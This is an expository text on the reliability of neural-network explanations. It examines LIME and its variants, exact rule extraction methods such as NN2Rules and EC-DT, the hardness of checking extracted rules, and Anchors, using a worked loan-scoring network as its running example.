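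If we repeat both runs in the square of half-width 0.1, they both give (1, 3), because the score is linear there. The network always returns the same score for the same input, so the data contain no noise. Without a penalty, runs disagree only because a linear formula doesn't fit the model and each set of samples includes a different part of the misfit. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning about the formula's fidelity to the model.

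Larger samples reduce the disagreement, but slowly. The typical distance between one run's coefficients and their limits shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

The penalty can make LIME's explanations much less repeatable. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *Glime*, ran LIME twice on the same photograph, with 16,384 samples in each run. The Jaccard index of the two resulting feature sets, which is the fraction of features in either set that appear in both, was below 0.4.

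Tan and colleagues trace this to the weights. They give the default kernel width for images as 0.25, and in their version of the weight formula D² is the number of hidden regions. Each hidden region therefore multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−16), or about one ten-millionth. LIME hides each region with probability one half, so in a picture with 20 regions a typical sample has 10 hidden and a weight of exp(−160). With weights this small, the ridge penalty dominates the sum and shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Their order then depends largely on which few samples happened to be closest to the original picture.

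### Choices that matter without any randomness

Some of LIME's settings change the explanation even without sampling. Suppose each of the loan application's two features is either present or replaced by a reference value, as regions of a picture would be. There are only four combinations, so we can query all of them and fit the formula with equal weights.

With a reference of zero income and zero savings, the scores are 0.1 with both features present, −1.3 with income alone, −0.5 with savings alone and −0.5 with neither. The fit gives income a coefficient of −0.1 and savings 0.7. With a reference of 0.5 for both, the scores are 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, and the coefficients are 0.35 and 0.25. The applicant's income is a slight handicap in the first explanation and the main reason for the approval in the second. Both explanations are perfectly repeatable, but the first compares the applicant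 with somebody who has nothing and the second with somebody in the middle of the range. An applicant who receives the coefficients without the reference can't tell which comparison was made.

For images, LIME's explanations can also depend on how it divides the picture into regions. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on scanned documents and used LIME to explain its decisions about invoices, budgets and forms. They varied how LIME divided the page and kept the classifier and LIME's other settings fixed. They measured agreement between runs with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the regions identically, and fidelity with R², which is 1 when the linear formula fits the classifier's outputs perfectly.

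| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (regions of similar colour) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC (compact regions of similar colour) | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Runs agree less when the division is finer, partly because there are more coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples. But a more repeatable division is not always more faithful. SLIC is much more repeatable than Quickshift but fits worse. The 4-by-4 grid is the most repeatable of all, but the text boxes did better when Telnoff and colleagues tested whether restoring the top-ranked regions to a blank page brought back the classifier's confidence.

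A poor division can also hide what an auditor is looking for. Many of these documents carry an identification code that reveals their category, and classifiers are known to exploit it. In a sample of 60 documents, the explanation based on text boxes ranked the code first in 15. In those 15, the SLIC explanation ranked it among the top five regions only 5 times, and the code's average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The comparison covers only documents where the text-box explanation ranked the code first, so it can't show how often the SLIC explanation ranked the code highly when the text-box explanation didn't. Still, a SLIC explanation could have reassured an auditor about a classifier that was using the code.

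Limiting the number of features LIME reports also turns small numerical differences into different lists of features. On the other side of the line x1 = x2 from our applicant, income and savings have exactly equal weights. If LIME may report only one feature there, sampling error determines which one, so two applicants with identical records could receive different "main reasons".

### When a zero weight means something

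The main positive result about LIME is that the coefficient of a feature the model ignores approaches zero as the number of samples grows, provided that the samples vary each feature independently and the weights treat each feature separately. In a finite run, such a feature still gets a small coefficient by chance.

A stronger result holds when the model is linear. With high probability, the surrogate's coefficients then settle close to values that one can calculate in advance. Each value is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, but the constant of proportionality can differ between features.

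The version of LIME for tables sorts each feature into bins, four by default, and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the applicant. Suppose the bank replaced its network with the formula x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 for every applicant, where x1 is income and x2 is savings, and the samples cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly with equal weights. The applicant's income of 0.8 is in the top quarter, where the average is 0.875, compared with 0.375 across the other three quarters. The coefficient for income is this difference times income's weight in the formula, or 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The applicant's savings of 0.6 are in the third quarter, where the average is 0.625, compared with about 0.458 elsewhere. The coefficient for savings is therefore about 0.167 × 3 = 0.5. LIME gives income and savings equal coefficients, although the formula gives savings three times the weight of income.

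With three bins, the coefficient for savings is zero however large the slope, while the coefficient for income is still 0.5. The applicant's savings now fall in the middle third, where the average is 0.5, the same as the average of the other two thirds. An unlucky kernel width can also cancel a coefficient, because it changes how heavily LIME weights the samples on either side of the applicant's bin. So although LIME gives a zero coefficient to a feature that doesn't matter, it can also give one to a feature that matters a great deal.

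Binning also prevents the surrogate from being exact. The surrogate gives every applicant in the same pair of bins the same score, so its error generally stays above zero even with a linear model and unlimited samples.

### What the repairs change

Most of the many variants of LIME change either how precisely it estimates its target formula or the formula itself. Only changing the formula can remove the errors in the table of standard deviations above.

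S-LIME belongs to the first kind. It uses the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of random samples vary, to test whether it has enough samples to settle the explanation, and draws more if it does not. For our applicant and the square of half-width 0.2, S-LIME would converge to (1.09, 2.91), not (1, 3). If two features matter equally, more samples would not produce a stable order, because there is no true order.

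GLIME, the method of Tan and colleagues, comes in versions of both kinds. One version builds the weights into the sampling. It hides regions less often than LIME and counts every sample equally, whereas LIME hides half the regions and then gives the result almost no weight. At a kernel width of 1, this version keeps each region with a probability of 73%. Tan and colleagues prove that its target is the same as LIME's if the penalty is rescaled to match, and report that the estimate approaches the target exponentially faster when there is a penalty. This version improves repeatability because it reduces the variance without changing the target.

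The other version of GLIME changes the neighbourhood. When LIME replaces half of a picture with black, the result is far from the original, at a distance of about √½, or 0.7, times the length of the picture as a vector of pixel values. Tan and colleagues measured almost exactly this distance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. LIME also only moves pixels towards the reference value, here black, so it never tests what happens when a pixel gets brighter. GLIME can instead draw samples close to the picture and in all directions around it. This removes the dependence on the reference value and improves local fidelity, but the user still has to choose how far the samples spread.

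BayLIME combines the samples with a prior, which is an estimate of the weights made before sampling. Suppose the prior is (2, 2) and has the same influence as the data. The two four-sample runs above then give (1.625, 2.375) and (1.5, 2.5) instead of (1.25, 2.75) and (1, 3). The gap between them is halved, but both answers are further from the truth. With a prior of (1, 3), the first run would move closer to the truth, to (1.125, 2.875), and the second would stay at (1, 3). A prior always makes runs more alike, but its effect on fidelity depends on whether the prior is right.

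DLIME, or deterministic LIME, doesn't use random samples. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the applicant and fits the formula to that cluster's members. If the cluster consisted of the five applicants in the first table, at (0.8, 0.6), (0.9, 0.7), (0.7, 0.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.5), the fit would give weights of (1.375, 2.625) every time. These weights are less accurate than those from either of the four-sample runs.

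Real neighbours have the advantage of being plausible inputs, but using them loses the guarantee about ignored features. Features in real data tend to vary together, so if a feature the model ignores is correlated with the nonlinear part of the model's response to income, the fit can give that feature a nonzero weight.

### How repeatable LIME is in practice

Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*, compared several of these variants. They trained a neural network and a support vector machine on each of four datasets, two of diabetes records and two of student-depression records, each covering 500 to 800 people. They then ran every explainer five times on 40 decisions per model and computed the Jaccard index of the top three features across runs. If two runs differ by one feature out of three, the index is 0.5.

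Plain LIME averaged between 0.787 and 0.917, S-LIME between 0.935 and 1, and BayLIME between 0.954 and 1. DLIME necessarily scored 1 throughout. ITL-LIME, the study's own method, also scored 1 throughout. It fits its formula to real cases from the dataset at hand and from a larger, related one.

Raza and colleagues also measured fidelity by comparing the surrogate's decisions with the model's. They report the F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement on the positive class, and the AUC, where 1 means that the surrogate ranks all the model's positive cases above its negative ones and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the neural network on diabetes records from the Virgin Islands:

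| Method | Jaccard index between runs | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.790 | 0.573 | 0.809 |
| BayLIME | 1.000 | 0.596 | 0.806 |
| S-LIME | 0.971 | 0.641 | 0.859 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.864 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.904 |

BayLIME went from moderate to perfect repeatability while its fidelity barely changed. Another variant, ALIME, which uses a neural network to judge how close the samples are, scored only 0.856 on repeatability, but its AUC of 0.885 was higher than DLIME's. The figures fit the analysis of mechanisms, except that S-LIME gained more fidelity than a method that only adds samples should gain in the limit. Plain LIME may have had too few samples here. The researchers' own method ranked first, but they tested it on the small datasets it was designed for, so its ranking is weaker evidence than the differences among the other methods.

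The Jaccard index is also coarse, since it ignores the order and size of the weights. Conti and colleagues propose a stricter measure. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input, plot the distribution of each feature's weight and measure how much the distributions overlap. They treat a ranking as reliable only as far down as the features' distributions all remain clearly separate. At their threshold, two features count as separate if their average weights are at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart, assuming the weights are normally distributed with equal variances.

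The comparison used 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, with random forests and other standard models but no neural networks. SHAP, which scores features by their average contribution across many combinations of features, generally produced more reliable rankings than LIME. For random forests on heart-disease data, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's for 74% of patients, and LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's for 36%, with ties counted in both figures. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical weights every time it was run, so its reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's in every case.

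Conti and colleagues point out that a completely unfaithful explainer can score perfectly on their measure, and that a faithful one can score low if the model itself gives two features nearly equal weight. Zhang and colleagues were less cautious in 2019, when they called LIME's explanations of a criminal-risk model trustworthy partly because the selected features hardly varied between runs.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile such an inference can be for models that detect attacks on computer networks. LIME's ordinary sampling can produce impossible traffic records, such as a connection whose largest packet is smaller than its average packet. The study compared this sampling with a version that draws more realistic values from the training data and then repairs any record that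 is still impossible. It tested three kinds of model on each of four datasets, for a total of 12 cases.

In six cases, ordinary LIME picked the same top features in every run. Switching to the new neighbourhood, with nothing else changed, lowered the Jaccard index in those six to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. The perfect agreement therefore depended on the neighbourhood as well as on the model and the explainer.

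In the other six cases, however, the realistic neighbourhood was more repeatable, and the mean index rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The two groups of cases, which had looked very different under ordinary LIME, looked almost the same under the new version. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair step together, so it's unclear which change was responsible. They also don't report the number of runs, the number of features compared or the random seeds, which makes the exact figures hard to interpret.

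The new neighbourhood also changed the results of a fidelity test. The researchers replaced highly ranked features with average values and computed the correlation between the features' weights and the resulting change in the score. The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 cases. For the neural network on one dataset, it fell from 0.49 to −0.30.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if two models agree on every valid input, an explainer that queries only valid inputs gives both the same explanation. An explainer that also queries invalid inputs may explain the two models differently. In the loan example, valid incomes and savings lie between 0 and 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.3, about a third of LIME's samples around our applicant have at least one value outside that range. If the bank changed how its network scores these impossible applicants, LIME's explanation would change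 even though every real applicant kept the same score.

### Fixing the random seed

Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the bank always uses the same seed, LIME draws the same samples and returns the same explanation for a given applicant. This formally meets the definition of repeatability, because the seed is one of the settings.

But the explanation still depends on the seed. If the bank's seed happened to produce the four corners in the earlier example, every run would give (1.25, 2.75). An auditor with a different seed might get (1, 3), and neither would discover the other answer by rerunning their own program. Two runs would have revealed the disagreement before the bank fixed the seed, but fixing the seed hides the error without making it smaller. For the photograph that Tan and colleagues used, a fixed seed would have raised the index from below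 0.4 to a perfect 1 without otherwise changing the method.

A bank could also abuse a fixed seed by trying several and keeping the one that gives the explanation it prefers. Its records would still show a fully reproducible procedure. Even if the bank chooses the seed honestly, the same seed can produce a different explanation after a software update, or if the program explains applicants in a different order and so uses different random numbers for each one.

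Recording the seed is still worthwhile because it lets an investigator reconstruct the explanation an applicant received. The investigator has to rerun LIME with other seeds and report the spread to show how much that explanation depended on chance. Averaging the runs would give a more stable answer, but in our square of half-width 0.2 the average would converge to about (1.09, 2.91) instead of the exact (1, 3).

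## Can a set of extracted rules reproduce a whole network?

For a small ReLU network, a short list of if-then rules can give every possible input the same decision as the network. The loan network has four linear formulas, and two of them never give a positive score to anyone in their region. The bank's decisions therefore follow from the other two:

- Approve if x1 + x2 is above 1, x1 is above x2 and x1 + 3·x2 is above 2.5.
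- Approve if x1 is at most x2 and x1 + x2 is above 1.25.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) meets the conditions of the first rule. The applicant at (0.9, 0.5) reaches only 2.4 on that rule's last condition, so the bank refuses. LIME and OpenBox explain one applicant at a time, whereas this list of rules covers every applicant.

Researchers have divided rule extraction into two main families since the 1990s (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020, *ERIC*). Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, so researchers have to measure the rules' fidelity on test inputs. Decompositional methods use the network's weights to work through it unit by unit, and some come with a proof of fidelity that covers every input.

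### Learning rules from the network's answers

In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that produces a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is above 0.6, and each path ends in a decision. TREPAN selects the tests that best separate inputs for which the network gives different outputs, and it queries the network for more outputs where the training data run short. Pedagogical methods need only black-box access and work with any type of network.

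Suppose a tree learner is trained only on the five applicants from the first table. The network approves those with savings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and refuses the two with savings of 0.5. The learner can separate the two groups by approving anyone with savings above 0.55. This rule has a fidelity of five out of five, but if applicants were spread evenly over the square, it would disagree with the network on 22% of them. For example, it would approve somebody with an income of 0.1 and savings of 0.8, whom the network refuses with a score of −0.5.

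More answers would give a better tree, but a tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold can never match the loan network exactly. Its thresholds cut the square into finitely many rectangles, and the tree gives everyone inside a rectangle the same decision. The network's border between approval and refusal runs diagonally from (0.25, 1) to (0.625, 0.625) and then to (1, 0.5). Finitely many horizontal and vertical lines can cross this border at only finitely many points, so the border must pass through the inside of some rectangle, where the network approves some applicants and refuses others.

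Such rules can approximate the border with a staircase. The single rule "approve if income and savings are both above 0.625" differs from the network on 9.4% of evenly spread applicants. With nine rules of the same form, at evenly spaced income thresholds, the disagreement falls to 1.9%, and with 99 rules it falls to 0.19%. Each tenfold reduction in error takes about ten times as many rules. With 99 rules, a test may miss the error, since a random sample of 500 applicants would contain no disagreement about 39% of the time.

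Access to the weights does not guarantee exactness either. Townsend and colleagues' method, ERIC, extracts rules from convolutional networks, which classify pictures by applying many small filters. ERIC is mostly decompositional, but it records only whether each filter's response is above its average over the training pictures and discards the response's exact strength. For a network that distinguished desert roads, driveways and forest roads, ERIC's 31 rules classified 81.6% of test pictures correctly, compared with 90.2% for the network.

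### NN2Rules: exact lists for categories

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids this loss by keeping both the state of each unit and the linear formula it computes. The method requires every input feature to be categorical, so the number of possible inputs is finite.

Suppose the bank recorded income and savings only as low, medium or high, and entered these into the loan network as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. To find out when h1 is on, NN2Rules takes the features in a fixed order, here income first, and adds conditions until they determine whether the unit is on. High income is enough, because the unit's total is then at least 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1. Medium income isn't enough, so the rule also needs a condition on savings. NN2Rules attaches a formula to each rule, such as "if income is high, h1 = x1 + x2 − 1". It then combines the rules for h1 and h2, adds up their formulas and keeps the cases in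 which the score is positive. The bank approves applicants when either income or savings is high and the other is at least medium.

The fixed order makes rules quick to combine but makes the lists longer. For example, if a unit depended only on savings, a list that starts with income would need a separate copy of each rule for low, medium and high income.

NN2Rules is exact for hidden ReLU units. It also accepts hidden sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but it treats them as on/off switches, so the proof no longer applies to the real network. A sigmoid at the output doesn't affect exactness, because its value is above 0.5 exactly when its total input is positive. Numerical features are a more serious limitation. If the bank's network takes exact incomes as input, the bank would have to train another network on income categories, and NN2Rules would explain that network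 instead of the original.

Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public datasets, after sorting any numerical features into three bins. Each network had hidden layers of six and three units. The extracted lists contain only rules for the positive class, and an input that meets none of them counts as negative. The full lists agreed with the networks on every test input, as the proof requires. Lal and Mithal also made shorter lists by deleting every rule that no training example met. They compared these with a simplified TREPAN that made no queries beyond the training examples.

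| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Short list's fidelity | The same, on the network's errors | TREPAN's fidelity | The same, on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

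The number of deleted rules is a poor guide to the loss of fidelity. Deleting 96% of the income rules lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point, while deleting 19 of the 182 car rules lowered it by 5.5 points. The exact income list is also seven times longer than a list of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data, because it has to reproduce the network's output for thousands of combinations that nobody in the data has.

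Lal and Mithal conclude that the lists can be "safely pruned". That holds for the income data, but on the nursery and car data the short lists reproduced only about half of the network's errors, so an auditor using them to investigate mistakes would miss the rest. A network is likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike its training examples, and the deleted rules cover those inputs. The percentages are rough because they appear to come from only about 32 errors for nursery admission and 13 for cars.

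A shorter list of rules can predict better than the network while explaining it worse. On the contraception data, the short list classified 65.4% of test cases correctly, compared with 64.7% for the network. The short list might suit someone who wants a readable replacement for the network, but explaining the network's decisions also requires accounting for the cases where the two disagree.

### EC-DT: trees with slanted splits

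*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) gives an exact method for ReLU networks with numerical inputs. Its program, EC-DT, builds a decision tree that tests whether each hidden unit is on, one unit at a time. For the loan network, the tree tests whether x1 + x2 is above 1 and then whether x1 is above x2. Each of the four paths ends in a linear formula for the score, and a final test checks whether that score is positive. In a deeper network, EC-DT multiplies out the earlier layers along each path, as OpenBox does. It discards paths whose conditions contradict each other.

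Because the questions can combine several features, the tree follows slanted borders without a staircase. Nguyen and colleagues compared EC-DT with C5, a standard program that learns one-feature trees from the network's answers. Their networks had two hidden layers of five units each. These are averages over many networks or trees per task:

| Task | C5 fidelity | C5 rules | C5 conditions per rule | EC-DT rules | EC-DT conditions per rule |
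|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a room occupied? | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Is a point outside a circle? | 97.5% | 38.7 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 11 |
| Which way does a scale tip? | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 10 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 84.9% | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Driving simulated sheep | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

EC-DT's pruned trees had 100% fidelity on every task, measured on test data or random samples. The algebra guarantees that the unpruned tree matches the network on every input, but that guarantee doesn't cover the pruned trees in the table.

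Whether exact rules are worth using depends on the shape of the network's decision boundary. For room occupancy, C5 needs only two or three rules with about one condition each and gets about one case in 2,000 wrong. Few people would prefer EC-DT's 13 or 14 exact rules with 11 conditions each. For the sheep data, EC-DT is both exact and shorter, since C5 uses about a thousand rules to approximate slanted boundaries and still gets 7% of cases wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a hybrid, Extended C-Net, which learns a tree that tests one output of the last hidden layer at a time, then translates the tree into conditions on the inputs. On the scale task, it reached 97.5% with about nine rules.

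They also tested LIME and Anchor, which finds a rule for a single prediction. Both had lower fidelity than C5 on most tasks, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because it combines their explanations of individual decisions into a description of the whole network.

These trees are harder to read than their rule counts suggest. To decide whether a patch of colour is human skin, C5 gives the rule "blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231". EC-DT's corresponding rule has eleven conditions like −0.47·blue + 1.51·green + 0.04·red > −5.23. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the region these conditions define as a coloured map, which works for two or three features at a time.

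Even these trees are practical only for small networks. On the HIGGS data, building one took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and 24 days for 30. Each added unit roughly doubles the time. EC-DT can also explain a single decision by following one path, which took 0.0035 seconds on average, but then it gives the same kind of local formula as OpenBox.

### Checking somebody else's rules

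An auditor may receive a rule list without knowing how the bank produced it, and want to check a rule such as "the bank approves everyone with income above 0.7 and savings above 0.6." This is easy for the loan network because its units have only four on/off patterns. For each pattern, she can solve a few linear inequalities to check whether the region of inputs that produces it contains a counterexample. None of the regions does, so the rule is true.

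Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that the general problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a computer can quickly confirm that a rule is false once it has the right evidence, but nobody knows a method that finds such evidence quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The evidence is which units are on and off for a counterexample, and which side of each of the rule's borders the counterexample lies on. Given both, the computer only has to solve a set of linear inequalities. Without them, the auditor may have to search through the possible on-off patterns, whose number doubles with each added unit.

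To prove that the problem is this hard, Wurm turns logic puzzles into networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies a list of clauses. If such an assignment exists, the network outputs 1 for some input. Otherwise, its output is always below 1. A fast way to check the rule "the output is always below 1" would therefore be a fast way to solve the puzzles, including ones that no known method solves quickly.

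The result covers rules with one-feature thresholds, rules with slanted borders, and "M of N" rules, which apply when at least M of N conditions hold. It also covers monotonicity rules, such as "an approved applicant would still be approved with more savings". The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be easy to check. But an auditor who has tried a million inputs without finding a counterexample can't rely on a general shortcut to determine whether one exists.

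Wurm also considers rule sets without a network. A set is consistent if some network could satisfy all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. The rules "approve if savings are above 0.8" and "refuse if income is below 0.1" are inconsistent, because an applicant with income 0.05 and savings 0.9 meets both conditions. They are also not exhaustive, because neither rule applies to an applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.6. A sketch is enough to see this with two features, but with many features, deciding either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking a rule against a network.

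The format of a rule list can avoid both problems. If the first matching rule determines the outcome and the list ends with "otherwise, refuse", every applicant gets exactly one decision. The auditor still has to check whether that decision matches the network's.

### What a finite list can determine

The bank's rules could describe scores as well as decisions, for example "if income is between 0.7 and 0.9 and savings are between 0.5 and 0.7, the score is between −0.3 and 0.5". But Wurm proves in Theorem 4 that no finite list of threshold, slanted or M-of-N rules can determine a ReLU network's output at every input, unless the network gives all inputs the same output.

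The proof constructs a second network that satisfies the same rules. In the loan example, the second network could score everyone inside this small square as if their income were higher by half their distance to the nearest edge. The applicant in the middle, at (0.8, 0.6), would get the score of somebody at (0.85, 0.6), which is 0.15 instead of 0.1. Applicants on the edge or outside would keep their scores. Every new score is one that the original network gives somebody in the square, so the rule still holds. If the bank added narrower rules, the same change would work in a smaller square.

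This doesn't contradict the exact list at the start of the section. That list is finite and describes a network that approves some applicants and refuses others, but it determines only the decision. A decision doesn't vary gradually from one applicant to the next, so the construction could change it only at the border, which the list specifies exactly. Many networks with different scores fit the list, including one that doubles every score. A finite list can therefore be exact for class labels, but an applicant can't tell from it how close she came to the border.

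EC-DT can describe the scores exactly because its rules have conclusions that relate the output to the input, such as "The score is x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5", whereas the conclusions in Wurm's rules involve only the output. The theorem doesn't apply to NN2Rules either, because there are only finitely many possible inputs and a list could give the output for each.

### Equal decisions, different workings

One rule can replace the bank's two approval rules without changing any decision: approve if x1 + x2 is above 1.25 and x1 + 3·x2 is above 2.5. This works because, whenever h1 is on, the score is the smaller of 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 and x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5. The single rule is easier to use, but it doesn't reveal that the network has a unit that compares income with savings.

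Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity (agreement between predictions) from internal fidelity (agreement between the processes that lead to them), and point out that the first does not guarantee the second. They study models made of many decision trees, but the distinction also applies to networks. One common test of internal fidelity compares the surrogate's ranking of features by importance with the model's. This is weak evidence if the rankings come from the outputs, since two networks with equal outputs will then always have equal rankings.

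Even a tree built from the hidden units can fail to show such a difference. EC-DT would produce the same tree for the loan network and its equivalent variant from the first section, whose second unit is ReLU(x2 − x1), except that "yes" and "no" would swap at one question.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found larger differences in trained networks. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer in each network. To test a set, they copied in its activations from a run on another input and checked whether the network's output changed to match that input. At a required success rate of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three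 and one needed four. A rule that states the task correctly would have perfect external fidelity to all of these networks on the sequences they get right, but it couldn't show how many units each one uses.

He and colleagues also constructed two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have the same probabilities of each output at a chosen delay after the input. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. An auditor with black-box access could therefore describe these outputs exactly and still be unable to determine whether the network has feedback loops.

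### Networks trained to be read as rules

Another approach is to train a network whose units are logical operations. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. In this logic, "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1), and "not a" has the value 1 − a. For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden units of the loan network already compute such operations: h1 computes "income and savings", and h2 computes "income and not savings". The score 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5 does not fit, because Leandro's method requires weights of −1, 0 or 1 and whole-number constants.

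Leandro's training procedures push the weights towards these values and finish by rounding them. Rounding the loan network this way would change the weight of 2 to 1 and could change the constant to 0, leaving h1 − h2. With negative values cut off at zero, this means "h1 and not h2", which describes the rounded network exactly. But the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) now gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the bank refuses her if approval requires a value above 0.5. Training would adjust the other weights to reduce such errors, but it would still produce a different network, whose formula would not explain why the original approved her.

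The experiments also show how much accuracy this approach can lose. Leandro ran three training procedures ten times each on six datasets and reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial puzzle with some deliberately wrong data, and classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, but the same procedure averaged 71.4% on that puzzle. On MONK-1, where always guessing the same class is right half the time, the three procedures averaged between 55.8% and 60.0%. Leandro also presents a readable formula for heart disease with 85% accuracy, but the main results give 60% for all ten runs of the procedure that produced it, so the 85% figure needs checking.

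In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) start with the rules and build the network from them. Their program, MACCHIATO, works with inputs that are all 0 or 1. It picks the few inputs that most affect the remaining errors, fits a small logical formula to them, adds this as a correction to the formula so far, and repeats. It then translates the finished formula into a ReLU network, with a small group of units for each logical operation. When its inputs are 0 or 1, for instance, a unit like h1 computes "and" exactly.

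This gives internal as well as external fidelity, because the designers know which units carry out each step. On artificial tasks, these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones of the same depth and width in several settings with few examples, and less accurate in others. Ghoukasian and Kratsios say that their method reverses the order of post-hoc explanation. A bank could use it to build its next model if applications can be expressed as yes-or-no answers, but could not use it to explain its current model.

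## Can a rule that explains one prediction be guaranteed?

An applicant doesn't need rules for the bank's whole network, only one that covers her own case. Suppose her income and savings are both 0.8. Her score is 0.7, so the bank approves, and an explainer gives this reason:

- The bank approves anyone with an income of at least 0.5 and savings of at least 0.7.

If applicants are spread evenly over the square, the bank approves 99.17% of those who meet these conditions. The exceptions lie in a small triangle where income and savings add up to 1.25 or less. An applicant at (0.5, 0.7), for example, meets both conditions but scores −0.1, so the bank refuses them. Raising the income threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 excludes the triangle, and the rule then holds for everyone.

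An auditor with black-box access can use sampling to support a claim that a rule holds at least 95% of the time, but showing that it always holds generally requires the network's weights. The same is true of rule lists for the whole network.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a program that searches for rules that hold with high probability. It measures a rule A by its precision. If c(x) is the network's decision for the applicant x, and z is a random input drawn from a chosen distribution D, then

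prec(A) = P(c(z) = c(x) | z meets A)

Anchors looks for a rule with a precision of at least τ, which is 0.95 in the paper's experiments. It can't calculate the precision of a rule for an arbitrary black box, so it settles for

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is 0.05. Here τ refers to the applicants who meet the rule, while δ limits the risk of an unlucky sample. Among rules that pass, Anchors prefers the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that a random input meets the rule. Coverage is 15% for the rule with the threshold of 0.5 and 12% for the one with 0.6.

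The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds conditions that are true of the applicant. At each step, Anchors keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on the precision of each candidate rule. It samples only two candidates at a time: the one with the highest estimated precision, and whichever of the others has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, set to 0.1. Anchors then samples the chosen rule until its lower bound is above 0.95, in which case the rule passes, or its upper bound is below 0.95, in which case the rule fails and gets another condition. To avoid being stuck with a bad early choice, Anchors carries ten candidates forward instead of one.

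An auditor could run a simpler test by drawing 59 random applicants who meet a rule. If the bank approves all of them, she can claim with 95% confidence that the rule's precision is above 95%, because a precision of 95% or lower would produce this result less than 5% of the time. To claim a precision above 99.9% with the same confidence, she would need 2,995 approvals in a row, and no number of approvals would establish 100%. Anchors needs more samples than this test because it compares many candidate rules and checks the bounds repeatedly.

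### What the 95% covers

The guarantee depends on the distribution D. If everyone who met our rule had an income between 0.5 and 0.55 and savings between 0.7 and 0.75, the bank would refuse half of them, and the rule's precision would be 50% instead of 99.17%.

For tabular data, Anchors samples by taking a random row and changing only the features named in the rule. The other features keep values typical of the whole population, which may differ from those of rows that really meet the rule. This may be why the rules sometimes fell slightly short of the 95% precision target on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three datasets, and average precision on the test data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, with two of the nine cases below the target.

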